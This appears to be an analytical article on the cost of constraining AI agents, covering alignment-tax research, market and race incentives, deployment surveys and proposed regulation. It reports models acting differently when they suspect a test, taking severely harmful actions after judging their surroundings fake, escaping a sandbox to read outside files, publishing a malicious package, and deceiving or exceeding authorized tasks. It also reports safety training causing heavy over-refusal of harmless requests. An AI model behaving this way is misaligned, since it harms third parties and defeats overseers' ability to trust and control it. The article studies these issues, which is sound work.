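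Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that signs of test awareness appeared to influence Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of Anthropic's audit records, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema argues that Anthropic has published little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

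A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it thinks somebody is watching. But in the capture-the-flag simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were fake. A model that reasons this way could behave worse in a test than in real use, or cause real damage when it mistakes a live system for a test.

Even a low rate matters if an agent works at scale. If each tempting situation carried an independent 3.1% chance of a crossing, the chance of at least one in 100 such situations would be about 96%. This is not a forecast, since situations like those in the tests may be rare in ordinary use. But a model that usually respects a limit is a poor substitute for software that enforces it every time.

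However, enforcement is only as reliable as the software behind it. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in Anthropic's simulations, but Anthropic reports in the model's safety documentation that an outside tester saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. Models are also getting better at finding such flaws. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities. An agent that can run its own code has far more ways to look for flaws in the software around it than an agent whose interpreter accepts only a few planned tool calls.

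## Whether the lost capability is an alignment tax

Anthropic released Mythos 5 without some of its training to respect limits, partly because employees found that version more usable. AI safety researchers call this kind of trade-off an alignment tax, meaning what developers give up to make an AI system aligned. An agent that fails tasks because it must follow a plan seems to incur a similar loss, but the plan changes what the agent can do without changing its aims.

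### Where the idea came from

In 2017, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared two hypothetical projects with the same ideas and computing power. One hurried to build an aligned advanced AI but took reasonable care, while the other took every possible shortcut. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less.

Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". In the published version of the talk, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), he distinguishes alignment, which is whether a system is trying to do what people want, from competence, which is how well it does so.

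LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developer time, computing power and lost performance as part of the tax, and describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, a system loses all its performance when it is aligned, which makes alignment useless in practice.

Christiano proposed two ways to deal with a tax between these extremes. According to the EA Forum's summary, one is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easiest to align or making existing algorithms easier to align.

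*Safety tax functions* treats the required tax as a function of how capable a system is, rather than as a fixed percentage. For example, an agent that can only read a calendar needs fewer safeguards than one that can move money.

### What researchers have measured in trained models

The alignment taxes measured in early work were small. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant to their models' prompts. On two tests of writing Python code, this lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a language test, it slightly lowered scores at every model size, although formatting changes affected scores much more. The researchers warned that stronger alignment methods might reduce performance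 more than a prompt does.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tested one such method at OpenAI by training GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original type of training removed most, but not all, of this loss. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

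Studies of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have found much larger losses. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. They used two sets of examples, one with short, fixed reasoning and one with long reasoning.

| Version of the model | Average score on maths and science | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
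|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals lowered the model's score by 31 points, while training on long refusals lowered it by 7. The short refusals also made the model much safer, so part of the difference is capability traded for safety. The size of the alignment tax also depends on the baseline. The model trained on long refusals scored 7 points below the reasoning model but 16 points above the original, which had no reasoning training and gave fewer harmful answers.

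Some of the loss comes from how the safety examples are written. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that training on text from other sources disrupts a model's own way of reasoning. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training it on them. Training on the original short refusals lowered its average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones lowered it only to 48.7%. Its safety score was 99.5% with the original text and 96.3% with the rewritten text. With two other sets of examples, the reasoning score still fell by about 14 and 16 points after rewriting.

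Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to remove the tax during training. At each step, their method compares the change that would improve safety, g_s, with the change that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, which means that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

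For example, if the safety change would move the model three units in a direction that doesn't affect reasoning and one unit in a direction that worsens it, the method removes only the harmful part of the change. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation assumes small steps.

Across tests of maths, coding and knowledge, the average score changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so by this measure the tax had almost disappeared. But the average doesn't show a cost that users would notice. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on one of the coding tests, and it began to refuse many harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. It refused 4.7% of these requests before safety training and 47.7% after, and further training on harmless examples reduced this to 22.3%. The 47.7% figure and the nearly unchanged maths and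 coding scores probably come from the same version of the model, because the safety scores reported with each are the same.

Researchers disagree about whether some alignment tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as an inevitable loss and notes that methods designed to reduce it still leave a slight one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

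Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory in which an alignment tax may or may not exist. It represents safety as a direction inside the model and capabilities as a set of directions. The tax rate is the square of the safety direction's projection onto the capability directions, or cos²θ if the angle between them is θ. The rate is zero at 90 degrees, 25% at 60 degrees and 100% at zero degrees. The theory assumes that models represent these properties as linear directions, which may be only roughly true.

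The experiments on reasoning models mostly used small open models and often added safety training as a separate last stage. They show that careless safety training can greatly reduce capability, but they don't measure the alignment tax on the best commercial models.

### Whether the term fits constrained agents

In Christiano's narrow sense, a fixed plan does not align an agent. A model that aims to empty the user's bank account still has that aim when its plan contains no payment step. In a comment on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape*, Rohin Shah notes that the framework applies the tax to alignment, not competence. An agent that falls for a prompt injection has arguably failed at competence, because it mistook data for an instruction. The capability lost in preventing this is closer to an ordinary security burden, like the time people spend logging in.

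The broader term "safety tax" fits better, because developers accept a less capable system in exchange for less risk. But it differs from the tax on trained models in three ways that affect how developers can absorb or reduce the loss.

A predeclared plan reduces an agent's capability while the agent is running. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A plan leaves the model unchanged, so the comparison is between two scaffolds for the same model.

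The capability lost to an enforced plan also depends on the task. The plan mainly lowers success on dynamic tasks, whereas refusal training made Huang and colleagues' model worse at harmless maths problems.

A company that buys access to a commercial model can't undo the model's safety training, but it can usually remove a plan requirement by replacing a strict scaffold with a looser one. This makes the tax easier to avoid than one imposed by safety training, whether or not the requirement brings a benefit.

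### What people pay with

Constrained agents can fail more tasks, use more tokens, take longer, and require more developer time and human approvals. These don't always increase together. Kumar and colleagues' workflows used fewer tokens than loops but took about six weeks to develop, while Prudentia reduced approvals but used more tokens.

A company could compare these costs by converting them into money. Suppose an approval takes 30 seconds of an employee's time at $40 an hour, and a failed task costs $5 to redo by hand. The table compares made-up agents over 1,000 tasks.

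| Cost | Loop with approvals | Loop without approvals | Constrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Approvals | $1,000 (3,000 approvals) | $0 | $167 (500 approvals) |
| Failed tasks | $500 (100 failures) | $500 (100 failures) | $750 (150 failures) |
| Total | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,917 |

The constrained agent fails 50% more tasks and uses twice as many tokens, but it costs 4% less than a loop whose actions a person approves. It costs 92% more than an unsupervised loop. The alignment tax is therefore negative for a company that would otherwise have a person approve actions, and large for one that would otherwise run the loop unsupervised.

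These totals leave out delay, development and the cost of accidents. The constrained agent would break even with the unsupervised loop if it prevented one $10,000 loss in about every 11,000 tasks.

### Whether the tax can be negative

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that a significant tax looks increasingly unlikely. A negative tax means that alignment work makes a system more capable overall. The post reports a survey of over 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive goals. The survey measured researchers' opinions rather than the tax itself.

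InstructGPT provides better evidence, since people preferred a small model trained on human feedback to a huge one without that training. Customers could likewise prefer constrained agents, because they want reliable products. Imprint's script for marking merged code changes, for example, was more constrained and more useful than the model it replaced.

A reply to *The case for a negative alignment tax* objects that each safety check still adds some overhead. Before acting, an agent might predict whether the action will work and what resources it will use. Having the agent also predict the ethical consequences would add little development work, but each prediction would take slightly longer. The prediction step as a whole could improve the agent, even though the ethical part carries a small positive tax.

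The disagreement is partly about which baseline to use. Suppose a raw model completes 60% of tasks, the same model trained only to be helpful completes 80%, and one trained to be both helpful and harmless completes 78%. The tax on the last model is −18 points relative to the raw model and +2 points relative to the helpful one. The comparison with the helpful model matters more in a market because a competitor can sell that model.

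InstructGPT is closer to the helpful model in this example. Ouyang and colleagues report that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, and that it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible. Its popularity therefore shows that people value a model that does what they ask, but provides little evidence about what is lost when a model refuses.

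Tuned workflows beat loops in some of Kumar and colleagues' tests, but using those results as evidence for a negative tax has the same weakness. A competitor could give a free agent the workflow's procedure as advice, and might get much of the benefit without enforcing any steps.

Customers also pay mainly for the kinds of reliability that protect them. When Mythos 5 published a malicious package, the 15 systems that installed it belonged to other people. Buyers have less reason to pay to prevent that kind of harm unless they are legally liable for it.

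People who expect competition to eliminate any lasting handicap think even a small alignment tax matters. Ouyang and colleagues warn that developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds that difficulty of implementation also matters. Its method, which adds synthetic text about AI to a model's initial training data, needs no new algorithm and had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

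### Concentrating the cost on dangerous actions

A 2026 proposal would apply strong safeguards, which may be very expensive, only where a mistake could be catastrophic. A more carefully vetted model might handle these actions, or several models might check them. If a share f of actions costs m times as much as usual, the total cost rises by f × (m − 1). When 1% of actions cost ten times as much, the total rises by 9%, compared with 900% if every action did.

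This calculation requires someone to recognise the dangerous actions in advance. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags some safe ones. The table shows how much the total cost rises, excluding the cost of running the classifier.

| Safe actions wrongly flagged | 1% dangerous, ten times the cost | 0.1% dangerous, 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 9% |
| 1% | 17% | 108% |
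| 5% | 53% | 503% |
| 20% | 186% | 1,987% |

False alarms matter most when dangerous actions are very rare and the safeguard is very burdensome, which is also when applying it only to flagged actions seems most attractive. If 0.1% of actions are dangerous and the false-alarm rate is 1%, only about 8% of flagged actions are dangerous. A false-alarm rate this high is plausible, since Gong and Deng's system blocked 1% to 3% of harmless cases even with a model judging the mismatches.

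The classifier in the table also misses 10% of dangerous actions, which then get no extra protection, and an attacker would look for those. Claude Code's classifier would have missed most of one model's actions in Anthropic's test incidents.

Some dangerous actions are easy to recognise by the tool they use. For example, software can always tell when an agent calls a tool for sending money. On AgentDojo, the basic o3-mini agent needed fewer than one approval per completed task on average, so few actions were marked as consequential. But each of the benchmark's tools has a narrow purpose. A coding agent may do nearly everything through a command line, where the same tool can list files or delete them.

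Other actions are dangerous only in context, such as opening a web page whose address contains Alice's account number. A classifier that checks one action at a time may also miss harm that builds up over several ordinary-looking steps.

The calculation also works better for tokens than for failed tasks. A check adds tokens to only one action, but one failed action can make the whole task fail. If 1% of actions are dangerous and they occur independently, 18% of 20-step tasks and 63% of 100-step tasks contain at least one. A safeguard that often blocks legitimate actions could therefore affect far more than 1% of an agent's tasks. So could delays when the agent has to wait for a person.

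Developers can make recognition easier by requiring dangerous actions to go through a few narrow tools. Companies already do this when they let only a few employees use the bank account and have everyone else submit requests. An agent could investigate an unpaid invoice in a free loop, without access to the account. To pay it, the agent would have to start a fixed procedure that takes the supplier's account number from the company's own records, compares the amount with the original order and asks a person to approve any difference. The agent would keep its freedom during the investigation, and a tampered invoice could no longer redirect the payment.

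This is harder for work such as software development, where a dangerous change can look like any other edit. A company can apply its strictest checks when it releases the program, but the reviewer then has to find the dangerous change among all the others.

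## Whether competition pushes developers toward less constrained agents

A narrow, checked procedure for sending payments costs money to build and slows an agent down. A rival developer could skip the procedure and offer an agent that does everything itself. If customers preferred that agent, developers across the market would loosen their designs, even if most of them thought the stricter design was better.

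### The selection argument

This prediction rests on four premises:

1. Agents with fewer constraints do more work, or do it faster or more cheaply.
2. Buyers reward this.
3. Some of the harm from loose designs falls on other people, or comes too late to influence the decision.
4. No rule binds every competitor.

The first premise holds for some tasks but not others. Steps fixed in code limited the AgentX research agent, but tuned workflows outperformed agent loops on many tasks with a known procedure, so competition favours the constrained design there.

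The third premise matters because a company weighs only the harm it has to pay for. Suppose loosening an agent's constraints earns a company an extra b and causes expected harm h, of which the company bears a share λ. The company profits if b > λh, but society as a whole benefits only if b > h. If b is $10,000, h is $15,000 and the company bears 20% of the harm, the company gains $7,000 on average while other people lose $12,000. The company would keep the constraints if it had to bear more than two thirds of the harm.

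If a shop's agent refunds the wrong customers, the shop bears nearly all of the loss, so it has a commercial reason to be careful. That reason is weaker for an AI laboratory whose agent damages a stranger's server, because the laboratory bears much less of the harm unless a law or a court makes it pay.

### Tools, agents and services

Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the classic statement of the selection argument. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "tool" AI, which works out the best action and shows it to a person instead of carrying it out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it.

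The first of Gwern's two reasons why agents would displace tools is that people are slow. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. The pressure to remove the person grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose an agent works on a task for 60 minutes and a person reviews the result for 10. Dropping the review saves 14% of the total. If a faster agent needs only 5 minutes, dropping the review saves 67%.

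People may also stop adding much when they work with AI. Gwern writes that by around 2007, wins in "advanced chess", where people and chess programs play as teams, increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit.

The second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. It can also behave like a tool whenever acting doesn't help, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This resembles the argument that a closed-loop strategy can always imitate a fixed plan, and has the same weakness. A real agent has to learn when not to act, and Gwern's argument assumes it has enough data to do so.

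The two reasons support different kinds of autonomy. The need for speed favours letting an agent act without approval, but only the second reason favours letting it choose its own steps. A fixed workflow can run all night unattended, so a company that cares mainly about speed might prefer a strict plan without approvals to an agent that chooses freely but waits for a person to approve each action.

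Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

Eric Drexler offered an opposing picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text, designing a circuit or developing a new service. Together, these services could do what a general agent does, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own. Buyers would then choose the best service for each task, which need not be the most independent one.

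Drexler accepted that agents could be harmful and that someone might build them. The post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated". It argues that anyone who can build aligned general systems, from tool AIs or otherwise, could probably use the same methods to build misaligned agents. Bounded services would therefore not prevent somebody else from building an unbounded agent.

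Gwern's and Drexler's accounts each describe part of the current market. The major laboratories build agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives Gwern's explanation that users want them and they make business sense. But a model inside a fixed workflow works much like one of Drexler's services, and developers can put the same model in a fixed workflow or an agent scaffold.

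### A race between laboratories

Economists have studied a related form of competition, in which laboratories race to build the most capable AI. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. The first two are at the University of Chicago. Their model works as follows:

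1. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety.
2. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, which is worth a great deal.
3. Spending more on safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe, which the researchers call "doom", but delays the firm's arrival.
4. Doom harms every firm, no matter which one causes it.
5. Each firm chooses its division in the light of what its rivals are likely to do.

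When more firms share the same pool of resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed. Total speed and the risk of doom both rise.

A simpler contest, not part of their model, gives some intuition. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equal firms speeds up by 10%, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10% to 10.9%, a relative gain of about 9%. Each firm in the larger group also controls less of the total risk, so its own caution reduces that risk by less.

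Above a certain market size, the firms in the Chicago model keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can be rational. Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 100 and each firm loses 1,000 if doom occurs. The chance of doom is 20% if one particular firm stays out of the race and 21% if it joins. Joining also gives the firm a one-in-four chance of the prize if doom doesn't occur. Staying out is worth −200 to the firm and joining is worth about −190, so it joins, even though it would much prefer that nobody raced.

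The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where the two Chicago researchers work, says this could explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that applied to every firm would relieve each one of the pressure to keep up. In the model, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly can also lead its rivals to slow down. Giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model, but it can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they can also spend more on safety.

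The effect of additional firms depends on how a model represents danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, models an activity that threatens everyone with disaster if it exceeds an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for a race among three AI laboratories. The laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on the share of computing power spent on capability research, they take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the limit. It is 53.6% if the laboratories can still race but each must spend a quarter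 of its computing power on safety.

These numbers are not evidence that competition makes laboratories race, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example, then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing laboratories would choose that speed. If the whole period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would make them choose the assumed speed. The more useful result is that when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

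In other models, racing isn't inevitable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms risk disaster only when the more advanced one gets ahead of safety research, which improves at a steady rate. Both firms may race forever, even if safety research improves almost as fast as they can develop AI. But according to Gan's summary, this happens when the risk is low, and a high enough risk rules it out. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* models AI that could cause a catastrophe even if its developer lost the race. Under some assumptions, the only stable outcome is then for everyone to pause.

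In all these models, laboratories choose how to develop AI, not how tightly to constrain an agent. The reasoning applies to constraints on agents only where the winner takes most of the market and everyone shares the harm. In the market for customer-service agents, by contrast, a dozen firms can all survive, and a firm whose agent insults customers suffers most of the damage itself.

### Losing control without a catastrophe

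*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the selection argument from individual products to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, for example, and consumers, who earn most of their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, businesses and states could prosper without serving people's interests.

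Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to hand decisions to AI. Firms that keep strict human oversight would be at a disadvantage and might become uncompetitive. AI workers are easy to copy and face fewer rules than human ones. People and companies that anticipate automation would also invest less in human skills, which would make it harder to reverse course. No AI has to seek power or break its instructions for this to happen, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it.

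Fixing agents' steps in advance would not be enough to keep people in their jobs. A company that replaced all its clerks with scripts would need as few people as one that replaced them with agents that choose their own steps. But somebody would still have written the scripts and could change them, whereas the freer agents would take over many of the decisions as well as the work.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns long-run incentives, and they do not measure how much business a firm loses by keeping people in control. Evidence on current practice can show whether firms feel pressure to give up that control yet.

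### What companies had deployed by late 2025

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on working systems. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and 6 in pilot use. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and analysed the 86 responses that described systems in production or pilot use.

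In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system that helps clinicians get approval from health insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each step but cannot change the order. In only one case could an agent explore without such constraints, and it ran in a sandbox, with rigorous automated checks before its work could go live.

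In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than 5. Pan and colleagues cite this as evidence of static workflows, but it measures how long agents run without human intervention, not how freely they choose their steps. An agent that chooses all its own steps and stops for a person after eight would count among the 68%. The interviews are therefore better evidence about whether steps are fixed, although there were only 20 of them.

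Reliability was the main reason for these constraints. In the survey, 38% of practitioners ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority. Compliance came first for 17% and governance for 3%. The interviewed teams also put correctness ahead of security. Running costs mattered little to teams whose agents assisted expensive experts such as doctors and senior engineers, so these teams did not choose workflows mainly to save tokens. Most teams also had access to good models, since 17 of the 20 interviewed used proprietary ones, often the best available at the time.

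The study also weakens Gwern's argument about speed, at least for 2025. About two thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. Interviewed teams said agents working at this pace were still ten times faster than people doing the same job. Human review is a small disadvantage when the work can wait, as it could in 15 of the 20 cases.

Fixed designs could become a greater disadvantage as models improved. Teams had fitted their scaffolds and prompts to the behaviour of particular models, and a newer model could break them, so some teams kept an old model running alongside the new one. A rival with a looser scaffold might benefit from each new model sooner.

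Pan and colleagues recruited teams partly through their professional networks and events for people who build agents. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Only 60 people answered the question behind the 68% figure, so even if the sample had been random, the true share could easily be anywhere from 56% to 80%. The researchers advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

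The study covers a single period, so it can't show whether firms are loosening the constraints on their agents. Research prototypes in the wider survey took many more steps before human intervention than deployed agents did. Pan and colleagues interpret this as teams experimenting with autonomy and then reducing it for deployment, but they compared different systems rather than following the same ones over time.

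Imprint and Microsoft's Azure network team moved individual procedures back to deterministic control, one for reliability and the other partly to cut costs. Neither needed a regulator to require the change, because the constrained version worked better. AgentX moved away from deterministic control because the less constrained version worked better.

### How coding tools have changed since

Coding tools have moved much more clearly toward acting without approval. The table lists some changes that vendors made or announced in 2026.

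| Date | Change | What a person no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Code adds a command that runs an agent repeatedly | Start each run |
| April | OpenAI's Codex adds goals with completion conditions that software can check | Decide when the work is finished |
| May | Claude Code and other tools add similar goal commands | Decide when the work is finished |
| August | Anthropic announces that auto mode will become Claude Code's default on four of its plans | Approve each action |
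| October | Anthropic announces the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three plans | Approve each action |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode's automated check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's tests. Making auto mode the default lets agents act with less human approval, and if that result holds, the change could also make them safer. But the check would have missed many of the actions in Anthropic's test incidents.

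Experienced users had already been turning on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users. Their choice to give up a safeguard supports the premise that buyers prefer less constrained products. But it doesn't show that Anthropic would have lost customers by keeping manual approval as the default, since anyone who wanted automatic approval could switch it on.

The longest periods of uninterrupted work also grew, with the top 0.1% rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, according to a summary of Anthropic's data on jc-aiwiki. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so most use hardly changed.

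Anthropic concluded that users give models less freedom than the models can handle. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that Anthropic supports this with an estimate from the evaluation organization METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But many users would not leave an agent alone with work that it fails half the time, so their caution may be reasonable. Their caution also shows that buyers don't automatically demand as much autonomy as a product can offer.

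According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. But loops that start agents without a person's prompt were still rare in mid-2026. Lulla and colleagues found them in 217 of the 36,710 open-source repositories they searched, or 0.6%. The true share may be higher, because the search relied on traces that loops leave in public code, and developers can run loops privately.

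All these figures concern programming, where agents already chose their own steps. They show that people are approving fewer actions and starting fewer runs, but not that firms are replacing fixed workflows with agent loops, since a company could adopt every feature in the table and still use a script for other work, such as processing invoices.

### Different incentives for laboratories and their customers

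AI laboratories and the firms that deploy their models compete on different things. A laboratory sells one product for millions of different tasks and can't write a workflow for each, so it has to sell a general agent, and customers compare general agents by how much they can do unaided. A firm that uses the model for insurance claims knows its task and can write down the steps in advance.

Deploying firms and laboratories can also have different financial interests. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, loops cost on average more than twice as much to run as workflows, and the cost of a given run was harder to predict. When a laboratory charges by the token, the deploying firm pays it that difference. Lulla and colleagues report that some developers suspect this financial interest is behind the enthusiasm for running agents in loops. The suspicion applies less to flat-price subscriptions, where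 heavy use costs the laboratory money.

A deploying firm bears more of the harm when its agent makes an ordinary mistake, because it loses the payment or the customer. As this would predict, Pan and colleagues found that about half of the surveyed agents served the firm's own employees, and that interviewed teams often started internally because errors there mattered less. They also found that agents dealing with outsiders had especially restricted workflows, with fixed sequences of actions and required approval at critical steps.

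A firm that deploys AI agents may care as little as the laboratory that developed them about harm to people who are not its customers or employees, and competition gives neither much reason to guard against it.

### Reliability, audits and security failures

The need for reliability is the strongest commercial pressure toward constraint in Pan and colleagues' evidence, but that pressure may not last. If unconstrained agents become reliable enough, a firm that constrained its agents only to prevent errors would no longer have a reason to do so.

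Audit requirements depend less on how capable the models are. In five of the 20 interview cases, connecting an agent to older systems with security and compliance requirements limited what it could do or where the firm could use it. A bank that must show why it refused a loan needs a record that an auditor can follow, however capable the agent is. Fixed steps aren't always necessary for this, since less constrained agents can keep full logs too, but a fixed rule is easier to explain to an auditor.

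The need to check an agent's work also limits how much freedom is useful, because a team gains little from an agent that writes more changes than the team can review. Lulla and colleagues found that guides to loop engineering recommend starting with loops that only report problems, and letting them work unattended only after the checking agent has proved reliable.

Security failures have so far produced more political pressure than visible restraint in products. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to US Senate leaders about the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents", asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported, amid news of further hacks by AI agents, that leading AI companies had met White House officials in early August to discuss oversight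 of new models. That same week, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, replacing routine approvals with an automated check despite the incidents.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. The decision shows that competition doesn't always override a laboratory's own standards. But OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers dislike agents that exceed their instructions, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

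In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the organizers of a November statement against the company cited this decision. The race models would predict the decision if a laboratory that pauses alone loses its position and achieves little, though a single decision can have several causes. Commitments to pause concern whether to develop or release a model, and they do not determine how freely agents built on a released model may act.

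### What the proposed rules would cover

The selection argument's fourth premise, that no rule binds everyone, still largely held in the United States in December 2026. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Gan points out that it sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development, so in his model the race continues at the same pace.

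*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet official standards.

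These measures mainly concern models and their release. A model that passes every test could still run in any scaffold, from a fixed script to an unsupervised loop. Two parts of the SAFE AI Act are more relevant to agent design.

The first would let the government require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say this could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Such a requirement would limit how independently agents work inside laboratories but not require anyone to declare their steps in advance.

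The second would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would raise λ, the share of harm that the developer bears in the earlier calculation. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) similarly concludes that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment in the race to AGI. Under liability, companies can choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, which might be a fixed plan, a network policy or a better-trained model.

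The effect of liability on agent design would depend on who is liable. If only the laboratory were liable, a deploying firm could remove its own safeguards and leave the laboratory to pay for any harm. Laboratories would have less reason to make their agents stay within limits if only the deploying firm were liable. Courts or legislators would have to divide responsibility according to who controlled the scaffold and who trained the model.

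None of the three bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. The companies may also try to weaken whatever Congress adopts. The Chicago economists suggest that firms sometimes welcome common rules, but a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was, and saw the company's business interests behind the draft.

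Singapore's governance framework addresses agent design more directly than these bills do, because it recommends using software outside the model to enforce limits on agents. A binding version could require, for example, that agents move money only through a tool that checks the recipient and the amount. Every competitor would then bear the cost of the safeguard but could still let its agent choose the other steps.
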